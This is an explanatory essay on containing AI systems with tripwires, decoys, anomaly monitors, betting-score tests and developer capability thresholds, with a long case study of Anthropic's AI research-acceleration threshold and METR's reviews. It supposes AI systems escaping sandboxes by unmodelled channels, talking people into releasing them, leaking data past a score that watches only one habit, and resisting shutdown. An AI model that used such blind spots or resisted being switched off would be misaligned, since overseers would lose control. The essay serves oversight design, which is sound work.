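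The hardware may also have channels that the model of it leaves out, as in Arbital's example of a program that turns its own circuits into a radio. A metal enclosure blocks radio signals whatever they contain, and Saltzer and Schroeder already listed shielding among the standard precautions. But someone has to think of radio as a possible channel before they will install the enclosure.

The last forecast is about the people who receive permitted outputs. Suppose "replace the main pump" is one of the 1,024 approved messages. This is harmless advice for one power station but could cause a blackout if a thousand stations receive it on the same day. Free conversation is even harder to assess. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal experiments in which a person playing a confined AI tried to persuade another person to release it, and succeeded surprisingly often.

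Even careful labelling of data can't rule out an attacker influencing the system through its user. *PerMIT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL and has machine-checked theorems about what can alter an agent's memory, acknowledges that text on the screen can affect what the user types next. The system then treats the user's words as a trusted instruction, although an attacker may have prompted them.

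## Tripwires that trigger a shutdown

A system can escape a sandbox unnoticed if its overseer has missed a way out. A *tripwire* is a condition, fixed in advance, that halts the system or raises an alarm when it is met. This gives the overseer a chance to notice the escape in time.

Every tripwire has a signal, a threshold and a response. In a lift, a device measures the cabin's speed (the signal), and if the speed passes a set limit (the threshold), brakes clamp the cabin to its rails (the response). The brakes work the same way whether a cable has snapped or the motor has run out of control.

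The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the idea to advanced AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He described tripwires as mechanisms that automatically detect and react to "containment failure or attempted transgression". *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, objects that tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence. After a shutdown, the developers still have the same system and must decide whether to restart it, so the shutdown helps only if they use the time to find out what went wrong.

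### Decoys

Some signals are useful because no legitimate work produces them. For example, a company can leave a fake password in a folder that no task requires and sound an alarm if anyone tries it. Unlike a monitor, which blocks a forbidden action before it takes effect, this tripwire responds to an action that is harmless in itself.

Anthropic's safety policy web page (2026) lists decoys among the security measures the company planned in October 2024. The decoys include fake model weights, which are files that look like the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who tries to copy these files is probably trying to steal the real weights.

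Decoys cause some false alarms, for instance when a backup program opens every file it finds. An untouched decoy is also weak evidence that a program is safe, because a harmful program may never have come across it. If a harmful program had a 20% chance of touching each decoy, five independent decoys would catch it about 67% of the time, but the 20% figure is a prediction of what the program would do.

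### A thousand alarms a day

An overseer can look for unusual behaviour to catch systems that never touch a decoy. Suppose a system takes a million actions a day, one of which is harmful, and a detector flags 99% of harmful actions and only 0.1% of harmless ones. The detector will raise about 1,000 alarms a day, and about one of them will be real.

If every alarm shut the system down, it would stop every 86 seconds on average. If people instead spent five minutes checking each alarm, the job would take more than ten people working eight hours a day. They would also soon come to expect an alarm to be false.

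A better detection rate would hardly help, because the false alarms come from the 999,999 harmless actions. The false-alarm rate matters far more:

| Harmless actions flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 50% |

One way to get from the first row to the second is to check each alarm again. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic suggests having a small, cheap model scan everything and a more capable one examine whatever the first flags as suspicious. If the second model wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms, ten a day remain. This assumes the two models make unrelated mistakes, but they will often wrongly flag the same unusual actions.

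Decoys avoid most of this problem. If a decoy goes off by accident once a year and a real thief touches it once every five years, one alarm in six is real, and people have time to investigate every alarm.

### Adding up the evidence

Sometimes no single action is suspicious, but a change in the pattern is. Suppose a program normally contacts a new internet address in at most 10% of its tasks, whatever happened in earlier tasks. The overseer is worried that this could rise to 20%, and keeps a score that works like a gambler's money:

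1. The score starts at 1.
2. After each task in which the program contacts a new address, the overseer doubles the score.
3. After every other task, the overseer multiplies the score by 8/9.
4. If the score reaches 1,000, the overseer stops the program.

Each multiplier is the probability of an outcome at a 20% rate divided by its probability at a 10% rate. This gives 20/10 = 2 for a task with a new address and 80/90 = 8/9 for a task without one. If the true rate is 10%, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. If the true rate is lower, the gambler loses on average.

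Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939, limits how often such a score can get high by luck. If the score starts at 1, never goes below zero, and comes from bets that are fair or worse, then for any *α* between 0 and 1

P(the score ever reaches 1/*α*) ≤ *α*

For a threshold of 1,000, *α* is 0.1%. To see why, suppose the gambler quits on reaching 1,000. No rule for quitting can make a fair game profitable, so the average final score is at most 1. If the gambler reached 1,000 in 1% of games, those games alone would bring the average to 10.

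Markov's inequality gives the same limit for a single moment, and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes the result as an extension of it to all moments at once. The limit therefore covers the program's whole life, "even infinitely far into the future", as *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) puts it. An overseer who instead ran a separate test every day, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, would have about a 31% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

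Scores of this kind were in use before statisticians thought of them as bets. According to *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), Abraham Wald's sequential test, a classic method for deciding when to stop collecting data, depends on the same property.

A tripwire's threshold can be higher than its false-alarm limit requires. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) notes that a test with a 5% limit may raise a false alarm only 3.2% of the time. An overseer who decides beforehand how long to watch can sometimes use a lower threshold and detect problems sooner, but may lose the false-alarm guarantee by watching for longer than planned.

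### What the score can miss

The chance of catching the program depends on a theory of what it might be doing, although the limit on false alarms does not. If the program starts contacting new addresses in 20% of its tasks, the score takes about 160 tasks on average to reach 1,000. If it leaks data through shared files instead, and still contacts new addresses in 10% of its tasks, the score typically falls to about 0.03 after 100 tasks.

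*Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) uses a betting strategy whose minimum growth depends on the average payoff of its bets, each of which pays between −1 and 1. If the average is 0.2, the strategy's wealth is guaranteed to reach 1,000 within about 3,000 rounds. If the average is 0.1, this could take up to about 13,000 rounds, and if the average is zero, the wealth may never reach 1,000.

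An overseer can bet on several guesses at once. Splitting the initial score equally between ten bets keeps the game fair, but one successful bet then has to grow 10,000-fold instead of 1,000-fold, which takes only about 50 more tasks in the example. A threat that matches none of the guesses still goes unnoticed.

The overseer also must know what normal behaviour looks like. If the company opens a foreign office and the program starts contacting new addresses in 20% of its tasks for good reasons, the score will stop it as quickly as if the reasons were bad. The overseer might then want to change the bets, but *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) warns that Ville's inequality doesn't by itself justify changing the bets or the experiment partway through.

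### Stopping in time

A tripwire prevents harm only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time left before the harm is irreversible

Suppose a program starts copying a one-terabyte confidential file over a connection that carries one gigabyte a second, which takes about 17 minutes. A guard who needs half an hour to investigate an alarm will be too late, but an automatic switch that cuts the connection within a second will keep nearly all of the file from being copied. The overseer could also limit the connection to 10 megabytes a second. The copy would then take about 28 hours, which gives the guard plenty of time.

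Slow detection uses up part of this time. At one task a minute, the betting score would take nearly three hours to catch the change it was designed for. If a single email can do the damage, a tripwire that reacts after the email is sent can't prevent it, so the overseer needs a monitor that checks the email before it goes out.

The system may also resist being stopped. A robot can't fetch coffee after someone switches it off, so a capable system with almost any goal has a reason to keep its off-switch from working. If developers wait until tests show that a system is dangerously capable, it may already be able to prevent its own shutdown, so they need a warning at a lower level of ability.

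### Thresholds for developers

AI companies' safety policies contain tripwires of this kind, which apply to the developers as well as to their systems. The signal is evidence of what a model can do, the threshold is a level of ability, and the response is a set of safeguards or a pause.

Most tests of AI models are much easier than the dangerous tasks they are supposed to warn about, so failure is reassuring but a pass doesn't establish whether the model is dangerous. A 2024 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, proposes combining tripwires with "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in principle. In one example, a model has to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Such tests are expensive, but they come close to measuring the dangerous ability itself.

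Anthropic's early policy tried to build in a margin of a sixfold increase in the scale of training, so that its tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to provide this margin, and that it couldn't predict abilities confidently enough with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

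Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a threshold for AI systems that automate AI research. Either of two conditions is enough to meet it:

- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall abilities to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and twice as fast as the best sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for much of the difference, and further acceleration must seem likely.

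"Twice as fast" means two years' progress in one. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to training at 9 times the scale, a year at double speed is equivalent to training at 81 times the scale (9 × 9).

This tripwire is looser than the one in a lift. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The planned response also doesn't include a shutdown. The company plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, further tests of its models' behaviour, and reports that outsiders will review. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic has committed to pursuing the relevant goals whatever its competitors do.

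### An alarm set off by a forecast

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR read a private version of the report and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version said the true figure could plausibly be above two.

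METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the company might already have crossed the threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

METR published a broader study on the same day, after 11 weeks of examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

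Five days later, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the decision was "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the filing was about where the company's research was heading.

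### Reasons to act on expectation

Benchmarks measure models that already exist, so they can show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. This has already happened at Anthropic, which added to its filing on 2 November that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

The delay matters more if each improvement in AI speeds up the next one. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in its study, estimates how much faster researchers must be working for the overall pace of progress to double. Models improve because developers use more computing power and find better methods. If the whole acceleration comes from better methods, researchers must be finding them two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments.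 If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest discoveries run out sooner. The estimate is very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

Extensive logging and new security systems can take months to build, so a company that waits for proof of acceleration may not have them ready when it needs them. The timing condition then requires an earlier signal, and a forecast may be the only one available. Starting to build the systems too early wastes some money and effort but doesn't require anyone to stop work.

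### Reasons to wait for observation

Outsiders can't check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Zinner notes that METR's list of what it couldn't share includes forecasts for future models. The filing omits which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, and when.

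Even experts have poor records on this question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. These errors make it hard to trust a tripwire that depends on such predictions. Because they were underestimates, they are also a reason not to wait for experts to agree.

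The measurements may also overstate what AI can do for research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If research depends heavily on this kind of judgement, progress may slow once AI has sped up everything else. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) reports that METR's staff also find the relevant abilities increasingly hard to measure.

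The most serious objection is that a developer controls when the alarm sounds if its own forecast sets it off. Anthropic's forecast set off the alarm early, but a less careful company could avoid ever triggering its own threshold by continuing to forecast slow progress. A policy can reduce this danger by letting either an observation or a forecast set off the alarm, as Anthropic's does, so that a forecast of slow progress can't override the measurements. Outside evaluators would also need to see the measurements.

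A forecast is therefore a good reason to start precautions that are slow to build and easy to reverse. It is a weaker reason to force a company to stop, because the company or its critics could dispute the forecast indefinitely.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed using a model's *loss* as a signal that leaves less room for dispute. Developers can measure loss after the first stage of training, and it reflects how well the model predicts text. Companies would agree on limits for the loss and promise not to pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems,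 so a model could become much more capable without reaching the limit.

### What still has to be forecast

The designer of a tripwire doesn't have to predict which harmful action a system will choose, but does have to predict that the action will produce the signal. Designers have to guess where an intruder will look when they place a decoy, and which habits will change and how much ordinary work will vary when they set up a betting score.

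The time left before irreversible harm depends on the system's abilities and its surroundings, so a faster system or a faster network connection shortens it. A developer's threshold requires a longer forecast, because the developer has to know how quickly abilities will grow while it builds the safeguards.

Somebody also has to predict whether people will carry out the shutdown. Switching off a system that a hospital relies on could harm patients, and switching off a company's best-selling model would cost it a lot of money. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says that Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely.
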